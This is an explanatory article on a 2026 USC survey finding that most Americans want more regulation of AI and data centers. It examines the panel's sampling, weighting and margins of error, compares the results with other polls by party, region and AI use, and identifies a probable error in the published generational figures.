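# The USC survey of October 2026 on regulating AI and data centers

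## What is the USC survey, and who carried it out?

In a national survey in October 2026, 76% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and 78% said the same of data centers, the buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave those answers. 71% had no trust at all in big tech companies to act for the good of society when developing data centers, and 59% distrusted the national government to do so.

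Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), a private university in Los Angeles, surveyed 2,980 people in October 2026. They released the results on November 2, one day before the midterm elections, which are held halfway through a president's term to fill seats in Congress and many state offices. Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*, reported results for the whole country and by party, generation, region and how often people use AI. The survey used the phrase "big tech companies" for the largest technology companies. The article names no firms, and respondents may have had different ones in mind, such as Amazon or OpenAI.

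### The institutions and the authors

USC's Center for Climate Journalism and Communication, part of the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism, ran the survey and released the results. The center dates from 2022 and trains journalists and other communicators to tell stories about climate change. The USC Schaeffer Institute for Public Policy & Government Service published the article on its Evidence Base blog.

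The respondents came from the Understanding America Study (UAS), a standing panel of about 15,000 US residents who answer surveys online. It is a probability panel, meaning that the University of Southern California (USC) selects members at random by postal address, and nobody can volunteer to join. An open web poll, by contrast, tends to attract people who already care about its subject. Other researchers can also run their own surveys on the panel, according to the university's *Understanding America Study* site. The panel's methods are therefore a reason to trust how USC found the respondents, but the team that ran the survey is responsible for its questions.

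Agsten is the climate center's first director and a scholar at the Schaeffer Institute. The climate center's staff page also lists her as executive producer of *Electric Futures*, the podcast for which the center made the survey. Bruine de Bruin is a provost professor of public policy, psychology and behavioral science at USC, and she directs research at the Schaeffer Institute's Center for Civic Society. She has a doctorate in behavioral decision research and psychology from Carnegie Mellon University, and her USC Price School profile lists the psychology of risk and public perceptions of climate change among her fields. The Center for Civic Society also studies trust, and according to its web page, its scholars are developing better ways to measure what drives it.

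In an April 2026 press release, the climate center named USC's Office of the Provost as the funder of the podcast "and associated research", with additional support from the university's Viterbi School of Engineering. The center is funded by grants from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Beedie Foundation, the Manaaki Foundation and Vere Initiatives. No technology company is among these funders.

"The Annenberg survey" on AI could mean the USC survey or one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which is part of the University of Pennsylvania. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports the center's results from 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 2026. Both surveys included a question on whether the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, so their figures are easy to confuse.

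### Why data centers became a campaign issue

In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults how much they had heard or read about data centers, which it described as buildings full of equipment that powers streaming, AI and online banking, among other things. A quarter said a lot, and half said only a little.

The size, number and planned locations of data centers have changed. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, an Associated Press story, distinguish smaller, conventional centers from the "hyperscale" centers that companies are building to meet AI's need for computing power. The country has thousands of data centers, with the most in Virginia and Texas. About 87% of existing centers are in urban areas, but developers plan to build most new ones in rural areas, near many people who have never lived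 close to one.

Data centers also use a great deal of electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in a 2024 report for the Department of Energy that they used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018. Their consumption more than doubled in those five years, from about 76 to about 176 terawatt-hours, and the laboratory attributed much of the growth to AI servers. The climate center cites this report in *The AI Conversation We're All Having* (2026).

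Public opinion turned against data centers within about a year. Brookings, in *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), compares a Heatmap poll of September 2025, in which 44% supported building data centers and 42% opposed it, with a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 2026, in which 64% did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. Those questions differ, and a person could support building data centers but not building them rapidly, without having changed their mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured the change more cleanly by asking the same question twice. It found that opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found even more opposition in a Gallup poll published in May. Seven in ten adults opposed an AI data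 center in their area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed.

 

Candidates in both parties attacked their opponents as too friendly to data centers or tech firms. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, ran an advertisement calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers". Husted had backed tax breaks for them as lieutenant governor. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centers but imposed new rules on them after his Republican opponent accused him of favoring tech firms. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, endorsed an "audit" of data center development, while his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, attacked him as too sympathetic to the industry. Brookings also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, in which both parties moved from mostly positive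 to clearly negative comments, with Republicans shifting further than Democrats.

Brookings traces the anger partly to household bills. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates, and the cost of living was already a central issue of the election. Brookings also treats data centers as a stand-in for AI. Residents have little say over how a company rolls out a chatbot, but a data center needs local permits, which a town can refuse. This doesn't seem to explain all of the opposition, because in the Pennsylvania surveys local opposition to data centers rose 12 points in four months while the share wanting more regulation of AI stayed level. People may object to a data center near their home for ordinary reasons, such as water, noise or the electric bill.

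On November 3, voters were to fill all 435 House seats, about a third of the Senate and 36 governorships. New York and Texas had already paused permits for large data centers. Brookings expected that defeats for prominent supporters of the industry would encourage more pauses. It also expected a slowdown to hurt technology companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and the stock market, which depended heavily on a few of those companies.

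A person can want more regulation of AI and data centers without voting on that basis. In September, Boudreau (2026) reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, for the polling project Navigator Research, that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but still far below the cost of living and jobs, and many respondents trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers. Researchers usually learn what moved voters from exit polls, in which interviewers question people as they leave polling places and reach early and postal voters separately. The USC survey instead asked Americans in general, before election day, what they thought of regulation.

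### A survey made for a podcast

*Electric Futures* is a USC podcast about the shift from fossil fuels to cleaner energy. Its host is Charles Zukoski, a professor of chemical engineering and former USC provost. The first season, in 2024, covered Imperial Valley, a farming region in Southern California, and the prospect of extracting lithium there. The second, which the climate center announced in June 2025, covered a new Southern California neighborhood whose homes generate and store their own energy.

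The third season, *The Data Center Next Door*, returned to Imperial Valley in April 2026. Lawsuits had stalled the lithium plans, and developers now wanted to build one of the country's largest data centers there. According to the climate center's *Advancing Climate Communication*, most residents did not know the project was coming when the podcast team arrived in 2025, and a public outcry followed. The *Electric Futures* episode list covers the valley's water, the promise of jobs and the local resistance. The team interviewed both the developers and their opponents. The season finale raised the question of whether people were pushing back against AI or against "something else".

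The climate center describes the survey as an attempt to learn whether energy rates and water use were "really behind the upheaval" or whether there was "something more." Season four, *AI, Data Centers, and Trust*, began on November 2, the day the survey results came out.

This origin probably helps explain why trust is so prominent in the results. The season's title contains the word, and a team that suspects "something more" than bills and water will naturally ask people whom they trust. But the article gives no figures on bills or water, the two explanations the center set out to test. It shows that distrust of Big Tech is common, but not whether distrust matters more than the price of electricity. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin present their figures as a selection and leave "these and other findings" for experts to discuss in the podcast.

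The climate center also has a point of view on AI. On October 7, in the month of the fieldwork, it published *The AI Conversation We're All Having*, in which Agsten wrote that she uses AI every day and that it has sped up her research remarkably, but that she also knows its "negative impacts", environmental and otherwise. In the same post, Angelina Silvestri, one of the center's research assistants, called data centers "extraordinarily thirsty". Views like these can affect the choice, wording and order of a survey's questions, and the decision about which answers to publish, but they had no bearing on which panel members USC invited. The USC result on AI regulation can also be checked against an outside survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked a very similar question in the summer. In that survey, 68% answered "too little", which is eight points below the USC figure but still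 a large majority.

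## How were people chosen, and how precise are the results?

The 2,980 respondents came from the Understanding America Study, a panel of people whom the university recruits by mail and pays to answer surveys on many subjects. The finding that 76% want more regulation of AI has a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. People who refused to join the panel, or who left it, could cause a larger error, but probably not one large enough to turn the majority into a minority.

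### From a postal address to the panel

The Understanding America Study began in 2014 with support from the Social Security Administration and the National Institute on Aging, according to *An Introduction to the Understanding America Study Internet Panel*. USC recruits members in batches, using lists of postal addresses bought from a commercial vendor. *Behind closed doors*, a study of social behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that USC first picks zip codes at random and then picks addresses within them, so it knows each household's chance of selection.

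Those chances are not all equal. USC recruits extra African American, Asian, Hispanic and rural members so that the panel has enough of each, according to *An online population-representative longitudinal cognitive dataset from the Understanding America Study* (Gatz, Darling and colleagues, 2026).

Under the recruitment protocol of the Understanding America Study, a household then receives a postcard and, a week later, a package with $5 in cash. The cover letter promises $15 more to someone who completes a ten-minute survey about work, education, money and health. Households that do not reply get a paper copy after two weeks, a reminder two weeks later and another paper copy four weeks after that. All letters are in English and Spanish.

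The short survey ends by asking whether the person would take part in other research. Those who agree receive their $15 on a prepaid card. They become panel members when they complete a questionnaire about their household, which earns them another $20. USC makes a last offer of $40 to people who agreed but never logged in. Other adults in the household can join too.

USC gives households without internet access a tablet and a connection so that they can join its online panel, and asks them to complete at least one survey a month in return. Including them matters more than usual in a survey about AI, because people who have never had the internet at home probably use AI less than others do. Members can answer in English or Spanish, but few choose Spanish. In the data that Gatz and colleagues describe, 98% of members took their first cognitive test in English, although 17% were Hispanic.

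### From the panel to the 2,980 respondents

When a survey is ready, members get an email or a postcard that describes it in one sentence and gives the expected length, any deadline and the payment amount. The Understanding America Study pays $20 for every 30 minutes. Members typically answer one or two surveys a month.

USC can invite the whole panel or only part of it. In May 2024, it sent a survey to all 14,588 active members, and 9,880 (67.7%) completed it, according to *Older Age Is Associated with Fewer Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*. The October 2026 survey had 2,980 respondents, less than a third as many, so USC probably invited only some of the members. Typical participation is 70% to 80%, according to the Understanding America Study's *UAS Brochure* (2024). At that rate, USC would have needed to invite about 3,700 to 4,300 people.

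The description in the invitation may affect who replies. Someone angry about a planned data center might be more willing to answer questions about it than a neighbor who isn't. The payment helps because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

### How weighting corrects the sample

Weighting means counting some answers more and others less, so that the sample matches the population. The Understanding America Study calculates weights separately for each survey, in two steps. It starts with base weights, which correct for unequal chances of selection. If one household was twice as likely as another to enter the sample, its answers count half as much.

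Base weights cannot correct for differences in who agrees to answer. *Money matters (especially if you are good at math)*, a study of income and satisfaction, shows the problem in an unweighted sample of 5,525 panel members. In that sample, 35.9% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 27.2% in the 2010 census, and 57.1% were women, compared with 50.9%. To correct for education alone, USC would count each graduate as about 0.76 of a person and everyone else as about 1.14.

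The second step corrects for several traits at once, using a method called raking. A computer adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one trait, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the computer repeats the cycle until all the traits match.

The Understanding America Study's past procedures weighted responses by gender, race and ethnicity, age, education and region, using population figures from the government's monthly Current Population Survey, according to its *UAS Weighting Archive*. *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context* (Saw and Kapteyn, 2025) lists the same five traits. The weights normally represent adults aged 18 and over, although the panel also has almost 700 teenagers.

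Region has to be among the weighting traits because the Understanding America Study overrepresents California. The panel includes an extra sample of 3,500 Californians. They make up almost a quarter of the panel, while the state has only about 12% of the country's people. Recent weighting procedures therefore treat Los Angeles County and the rest of California as separate regions.

The effect on the AI result would be small even without this correction. If Californians answered like the West as a whole, where 80% wanted more regulation of AI, counting them at twice their proper share would raise the national figure by only about half a point. The error would be larger on a question where California differed more from other states.

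The traits do not include party or past vote, though some pollsters use them. For a December 2025 poll on data centers, Caltech weighted 2,247 registered voters by party and by their votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. There is some reason to do so, since Pew Research Center's *Confronting 2016 and 2020 Polling Limitations* (2021) found that households in areas with more Trump voters were slightly less likely to join Pew's panel, even after accounting for local wealth, education and racial composition.

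If the same is true of USC's panel, the survey may include too few Republicans, but this could not explain a majority of 76%. Democrats and Republicans were 18 points apart on regulating AI, so a sample with five points too many Democrats and five too few Republicans would overstate the national figure by only 0.9 points.

### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled. At 95% confidence, if USC repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The formula is:

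margin of error = 1.96 × √( D × p × (1 − p) / n )

- n is the number of respondents, here 2,980. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.
- p is the share who gave the answer, here 0.76. The margin is widest when p is 0.5.
- D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance of an estimate. For a simple random sample, D is 1.
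- 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence.

A simple random sample would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 2,980) = 0.015, or ±1.5 points. The real margin is wider because some respondents count more than others. This weighting produces a design effect, D, of roughly n times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Correcting for twice the proper share of Californians would alone give a D of about 1.07, and each further correction tends to increase it. Members of the same household may also give similar answers, which raises D a little more. In 2022 the panel had about 9,800 members in 7,700 households.

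Agsten and Bruine de Bruin give no design effect, so the best substitute is one from a similar survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. That survey also used an online probability panel, and its weights covered the same five traits. With the same design effect, the margin for the USC survey's 76% becomes ±2.0 points, or 74% to 78%. The 2,980 respondents would then give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 1,774 people.

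The same design effect gives margins of ±1.9 points for the 78% who wanted more regulation of data centers, ±2.1 for the 71% with no trust at all in big tech companies, and ±2.3 for the 59% who distrusted the national government. The extra Californians in the sample could make the true design effect higher, but even a design effect of 3 would widen the margin on the 76% to only ±2.7 points.

Pollsters usually publish a single margin of error for a whole survey, calculated for an answer given by 50% of respondents. On that basis, the USC survey's margin would be about ±2.3 points, compared with ±3.5 for the Pennsylvania survey. The margins are wider for Democrats, Republicans and other groups, and for the gap between the parties.

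### Errors that the margin leaves out

Refusal at recruitment is probably the most serious of these errors. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, another study that used the panel, gives a response rate of 41.3% for the initial paper recruitment survey. Gatz and colleagues put the response rate for individual surveys at around 75%. Multiplying the two rates gives 31%, and some people who returned the recruitment survey will not have joined the panel, so a typical survey on the panel probably gets answers from fewer than a third of the households that USC first selected.

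A low response rate biases the results only if nonrespondents would have answered differently, and in ways that weighting does not correct. Suppose that the respondents, 76% of whom want more regulation of AI, represent 30% of the public, and that support is five points lower among the other 70%. The true figure would then be 72.5%, which is outside the margin of error. For the true figure to be 50%, support among the other 70% would have to be only 39%, and a gap that wide seems unlikely.

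More people leave after joining. Saw and Kapteyn tracked the panel's first members, who joined in 2014. (Kapteyn directs the USC center that runs the panel.) In the first year 13% left, then another 8% in the second and 5% in the third. Annual losses later fell to a few percent. Later batches have followed a similar pattern, but with higher losses.

Saw and Kapteyn also examined who keeps answering surveys. In a series of 28 surveys about COVID-19, sent every two weeks to 5,891 members, 62% answered almost every time. People aged 65 and over were 22 percentage points more likely to be in this steady group than people under 45, and Hispanic members were 11 percentage points less likely than others. Weighting can restore the right balance of age and ethnicity, but it does not correct for personality, which also made a difference. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of conscientiousness raised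 the chance of being in the steady group by 0.8 percentage points, and each extra point for openness to new experiences lowered it by 0.5.

Open people might be more favorable to a new technology. If so, their dropping out would make the public look warier of AI than it is. This is only a guess, because Saw and Kapteyn did not test whether dropout biases the answers to other questions.

Answering surveys every month may also change the people who stay in a panel. They may start to follow the news more closely, form opinions on new subjects or learn to click through quickly. Researchers call this panel conditioning. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little evidence of it in Pew's national panel. Repeated surveys had not biased Pew's estimates of partisanship, voting or news consumption, though joining the panel led slightly more people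 to register to vote.

NORC, a research organization, compared two rounds of a study on its panel, AmeriSpeak. Members skipped 0.63% of questions in the first round and 0.88% in the second, while "don't know" answers fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. The share who chose the first option on at least 70% of questions fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, whereas growing carelessness would be expected to raise it.

The evidence on USC's panel is thinner. *National Survey Indicates that Individual Vaccination Decisions Respond Positively*, which used the panel in 2014, cites earlier research to argue that there is "no strong evidence" that repeated surveys influence answers. But the panel was then in its first year, so its members had had little time to form habits. *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* also describes earlier questionnaires that asked caregivers on the panel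 how they used chatbots. These questions could have led a few people to think about AI sooner than they otherwise would have, but they are unlikely to have changed a national figure much.

### Details missing from the release

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin wrote a short article for general readers, and they left out several details that a specialist would want:

- The exact field dates. They give only the month, October, when the election campaign was at its height.
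- The response rate, and the number of people whom USC invited.
- The margin of error and the design effect.
- The number of people in each group, such as Republicans or daily AI users. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate the margins for the groups.
- The full wording of the questions, with the answer choices and the order. Small differences in wording can change results.
- The weighting. USC may have used the panel's standard weights or made special ones.

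Researchers who use the panel often publish such details. *Willingness of Older Adults to Travel for Medical Care*, based on a 2025 survey, follows guidelines from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which call for the dates, the response rate and the full questionnaire, among other things. LABarometer, a USC survey of Los Angeles County residents, uses the same panel. Its *UAS739 Toplines* (2025) gives field dates of August 28 to November 14, 2025, a response rate of 71% and a margin of error of 2.5 points for 1,289 people.

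The missing details may be available from the panel's data site. USC numbers its surveys, and LABarometer's survey, number 739, has a page there with its questionnaire and data. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin do not give their survey's number, which makes its page harder to find. Anyone can create a free account to use the panel's data, and USC normally supplies weights with each completed survey. A reader could use the data and weights to calculate the actual design effect and the size of each group.

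## How many Americans want more regulation of AI and data centers?

About three in four Americans want more regulation of AI (76%) and of data centers (78%). At least 73% want more regulation in every region, in both age groups and among people who use AI daily, rarely or never.

### The two questions

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report the share of Americans who say the government "is doing too little" to regulate AI, and the share who say the same about data centers. They do not report what the other respondents said.

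The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey suggests how the remaining 24% in the USC survey might split. Of the Annenberg respondents, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount, 8% said too much and 1% were not sure. If the 24% split in the same proportions as the Annenberg respondents who didn't say "too little", about 17% of Americans think the government regulates AI about the right amount and 6% think it does too much.

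Far fewer Americans want more regulation of business in general. Gallup has asked every year for more than two decades whether the government regulates businesses too much, too little or about the right amount. In 2024, 42% said too much and 27% too little, according to Hiester, in *Gallup: No strong majority favors government deregulation of business*. Some of the difference may come from timing, since the presidency changed parties between the two surveys and people may want more rules when they dislike the government in office. But timing could hardly explain the whole gap between 27% and 76%. Most of the people who want more regulation of AI must have reasons specific to AI.

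### The gap between AI and data centers

The two-point gap between 76% and 78% is weak evidence that data centers worry people slightly more than AI does.

If two separate samples of 2,980 people had answered the two questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±2.8 points (with a design effect of 1.67, as in the summer Pennsylvania survey), and chance could easily explain it. But the same people answered both questions, so the margin depends on how many of them gave different answers. Anyone who said "too little" twice, or neither time, adds nothing to the gap. The formula is:

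margin of error = 1.96 × √( D × (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

- b is the share who said "too little" only about data centers.
- c is the share who said "too little" only about AI. The gap is b − c, or two points.
- D is the design effect and n the number of respondents, as before.

The two-point gap is probably real if fewer than about 19% of respondents said "too little" about only one of the two topics. For example, if 4% said it only about data centers and 2% only about AI, the margin of error would be ±1.1 points. If the shares were 12% and 10%, the margin would be ±2.2 points, and chance could explain the gap. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin do not report how many respondents gave different answers. Their results imply that between 54% and 76% said "too little" both times, but that range is too wide to show whether the gap is real.

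Even if the gap is real, only two more people in every 100 wanted stricter regulation of data centers than wanted it of AI. The order of the questions or a slight change in wording could produce a difference that small. Many respondents probably also had AI in mind when they answered about data centers, so the two results are better read as one finding than as a ranking.

### Results by AI use, region and generation

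The table gives the share who said the government was doing too little. A dash means that the article has no separate figure.

| Group | AI | Data centers | One figure for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 76% | 78% | – |
| Daily AI users | – | – | 73% |
| Weekly users | – | – | 77% |
| Monthly users | – | – | 78% |
| Less frequent users | – | – | 84% |
| Non-users | – | – | 76% |
| Northeast | 77% | – | – |
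| Midwest | 75% | – | – |
| South | 73% | – | – |
| West | 80% | – | – |
| Gen Z and Millennials | 74% | 75% | – |
| Older generations | 79% (probably 77%) | 77% (probably 79%) | – |

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin write that 73% of daily AI users said the government was doing too little to regulate "AI and data centers", and they also give a single figure for each of the other four groups by AI use. These figures cannot all be correct for both subjects, because the two national figures would then be less than a point apart. The national figures round to 76% and 78%, so they must differ by at least a point. The group figures may describe only one of the subjects, or an average of the two.

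The regional figures are more consistent with the national result. The Northeast has about 17% of the US population, the Midwest 21%, the South 38% and the West 24%. Weighting the four results by those shares gives 75.8%, which rounds to the published 76%. The article describes the regional numbers for data centers only as "similar".

The seven-point gap between the West and the South is probably not due to chance, since its margin of error would be about ±5 points if USC's respondents were spread across the regions like the population. The other regional gaps are too small to interpret. Party may explain a small part of the gap between the West and the South, because Democrats want regulation more often than Republicans and the West has more Democrats. If the share of Democrats were ten points higher in the West than in the South, and the share of Republicans ten points lower, the 18-point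 gap between the parties would account for only 1.8 of the seven points.

### Why non-users want regulation less often than rare users

Support for more regulation was lowest among people who use AI daily, at 73%. It rose as use fell, reaching 84% among people who use AI less than monthly, but was only 76% among people who never use it.

The eight-point drop between non-users and people who use AI less than monthly may be due to chance. To exceed the margin of error, it would require about 320 people in each group, or 11% of the sample, which seems likely for non-users but less certain for the other group. The three-point difference between daily users and non-users is well within the range of chance.

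The Pennsylvania surveys cannot settle the question because they define the groups differently. They count anyone who did not use AI in the past month as a non-user, so their non-users include many people whom USC would call less frequent users. In the summer survey, 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users said "too little". In the spring, the figures were 67%, 70% and 60%. Heavy users were the least likely to want more regulation in both rounds, as in the USC survey, but non-users and light users were about equally likely to want it.

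If the drop is real, it may be because people who use AI more tend to know more about it but worry about it less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, found that people were more supportive of regulating AI if they saw it as a high risk, and also if they knew more about it. In the Pennsylvania survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. But only 53% of non-users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 76% of light users and 91% of heavy users. Demand for regulation could therefore peak among light users, because they know enough to want rules and are still worried. This is conjecture, since nobody has tested the explanation on USC's data, and the seven-country study pooled its results, so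 the pattern may not hold in the United States.

Another possibility is that some non-users dislike regulation of any kind as well as AI. In the Pennsylvania summer survey, 13% of non-users said the government had done too much to regulate AI, compared with 6% of heavy users, which is odd given non-users' low opinion of the technology. Others may have misread the question, for instance as asking whether the government was too involved with AI.

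Age is unlikely to explain the lower figure for non-users. In the same survey, 34% of people aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of people under 30. But older people were slightly more likely than average to want regulation, so their high share among non-users should raise that group's figure.

### A probable error in the figures for older generations

The article reports that 77% of older generations wanted more regulation of data centers and 79% wanted more regulation of AI. The 77% figure cannot be right if the other figures are. The national result combines the two age groups, so it must lie between 77% and the 75% reported for Gen Z and Millennials (roughly, people born since 1981), yet it is given as 78%. Rounding cannot explain this, because a figure that rounds to 77% is below 77.5%, and the national figure would have to be lower still.

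Agsten and Bruine de Bruin probably swapped the two numbers for older generations. If 77% is the figure for AI and 79% the figure for data centers, both national results fall between those of the age groups. The swap would also make older generations match every other group with separate figures, including each party group, where data centers are one or two points ahead of AI.

The corrected figures only just fit the published national results. People born before 1981 are about 52% of American adults. At that share, the corrected figures give a national result of 75.6% for AI, which rounds to 76%. They give 77.1% for data centers, which rounds to 77% rather than the published 78%. The result would reach 78% only if both unrounded data center figures were almost half a point above the rounded ones, or if the sample included more older people. The mistake may therefore be a different one, such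 as a true data center figure of 80% or 81% for older generations. The article's chart also covers generations, and the survey data would settle the question.

The error has little effect on the main finding, but it changes the comparison between generations. As printed, support for more regulation is higher among older people than younger people by five points for AI and two points for data centers. After the swap, the gaps are three points for AI and four for data centers. The margin of error for a difference between two groups of about this size is roughly ±4 points, so the corrected figures are weak evidence that the generations differ.

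USC's 74% for Gen Z and Millennials together may also be an average of two rather different groups. In the Pennsylvania summer survey, 74% of people aged 18 to 29 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 49. The gap was 13 points in the spring, but most of the same people answered both times, so the second survey adds little independent evidence. The youngest group also had only 213 people.

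### The limits of a "too little" answer

People who say that the government does too little may want different things. One person may want a ban on new data centers, and another may only want the government to enforce the rules it already has. People also have a range of concerns about AI. In the summer Pennsylvania survey, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm employment. A law on children's chatbots would satisfy only some of these people.

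The answer also depends on what a person believes the government does now. Someone who thinks no rules exist might say "too little" but be content with the actual rules if they knew about them. This is a particular problem for data centers. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that opinion had worsened since January but that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. Some USC respondents may therefore have answered from a general feeling about AI or technology companies, without knowing much about how data centers are regulated.

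"The government" could mean Washington, a state or a town council. The difference is large for data centers, which need local permits. In the spring Pennsylvania survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Among non-users, 42% were not sure. Only 1% of all respondents were unsure whether the government had regulated AI enough. People evidently find it easier to say that someone should do more than to say who, though "not sure" may also have been a more prominent option on the question about who should lead. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents across the seven countries preferred international to national regulation, but the Pennsylvania question did not include an international option.

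The USC question, as reported, also leaves out the drawbacks of regulation. Rules could delay useful products, raise prices or send investment to other countries, and people might answer differently if reminded of this. For AI, there is some evidence that most would not. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In a University of Maryland survey, majorities in both parties still favored rules after considering arguments for and against them. But slower development is a vague drawback that few people would notice. Asking people to accept a higher electricity bill or the loss of a large local taxpayer would be a harder test of their support, especially for regulating data centers.

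Finally, the answer "too little" doesn't show how strongly people feel, but other polls have measured this. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll in May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. The total of 77% is almost the same as the USC figure, but only about half of those voters chose the strongest answer. Opinions were stronger in the Quinnipiac poll, where 74% said it was very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% said it was somewhat important. However, it is easy to call an issue "very important" when the question doesn't compare it with others, and neither poll asked people to rank AI against the cost of living or health care.

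Weakly held opinions also tend to change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer and measured how closely their answers matched, on a scale where 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Answers scored 0.55 on new data centers in the respondent's area and 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country. Many people evidently changed their answers within four months, and not all in the same direction. The center did not publish this measure for its question on regulation. The national share who answered "too little" to that question rose by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, but many individuals may still have changed their answers.

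## How far do Democrats, Republicans and independents agree?

Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents want more regulation of AI and data centers, but the Democratic majority is considerably larger than the Republican one. Part of the difference is probably due to Democrats' low opinion of the Republican administration. Democrats and Republicans usually agree more when pollsters ask what the government should do than when they ask whether it is doing enough.

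In the USC survey, 86% of Democrats said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 88% said so of data centers. The figures were 68% and 69% for Republicans, and 72% and 73% for "Independents and others", whom Agsten and Bruine de Bruin treat as one group. They write that the wish for more regulation "cuts across party lines", which is true in that a majority of every group shares it, but the size of the majority differs by party. On AI, 32% of Republicans did not answer "too little", more than twice the 14% of Democrats.

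### Could the gap be due to chance?

The gap between the parties is 18 points for AI and 19 for data centers. The margin of error for a gap between two separate groups is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( D × ( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) )

- p₁ and p₂ are the shares who said "too little", here 0.86 for Democrats and 0.68 for Republicans.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. USC has not published them, so 1,000 Democrats and 900 Republicans are assumptions.
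- D is the design effect, here 1.68, as in the spring Pennsylvania survey.

The 18-point gap on AI has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the true gap is probably between 13 and 23 points. This conclusion hardly depends on the assumed group sizes, because chance could explain an 18-point gap only if each group had fewer than about 70 people.

On the same assumptions, the 68% for Republicans has a margin of about ±4 points, so the Republican majority is also well outside the margin of error. Independents are clearly less likely than Democrats to want more regulation, but we cannot tell from the survey whether they are more likely than Republicans to want it, because the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

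### Party results in other surveys

Three other pollsters have each asked about AI regulation at least twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI. Navigator asked whether there should be more regulation, first in December 2025 (Russell, Smith and Cousens, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025) and again in October 2026 (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

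The table gives the share in each group who wanted more regulation or said the government was not doing enough.

| Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC survey, October 2026 (AI) | 86% | 72% | 68% | 18 points |
| USC survey, October 2026 (data centers) | 88% | 73% | 69% | 19 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 points |
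| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 72% or 61% | 53% | 24 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 88% | 80% | 59% | 29 points |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 | 83% | 67% | 57% | 26 points |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points |
| Russell and colleagues for Navigator, December 2025 | 63% | 52% | 59% | 4 points |

Every figure is above 50%, though some only slightly. The spring Pennsylvania survey included about 500 Republicans, so their 53% has a margin of error of almost ±6 points, and that survey alone could not establish a majority among Republicans.

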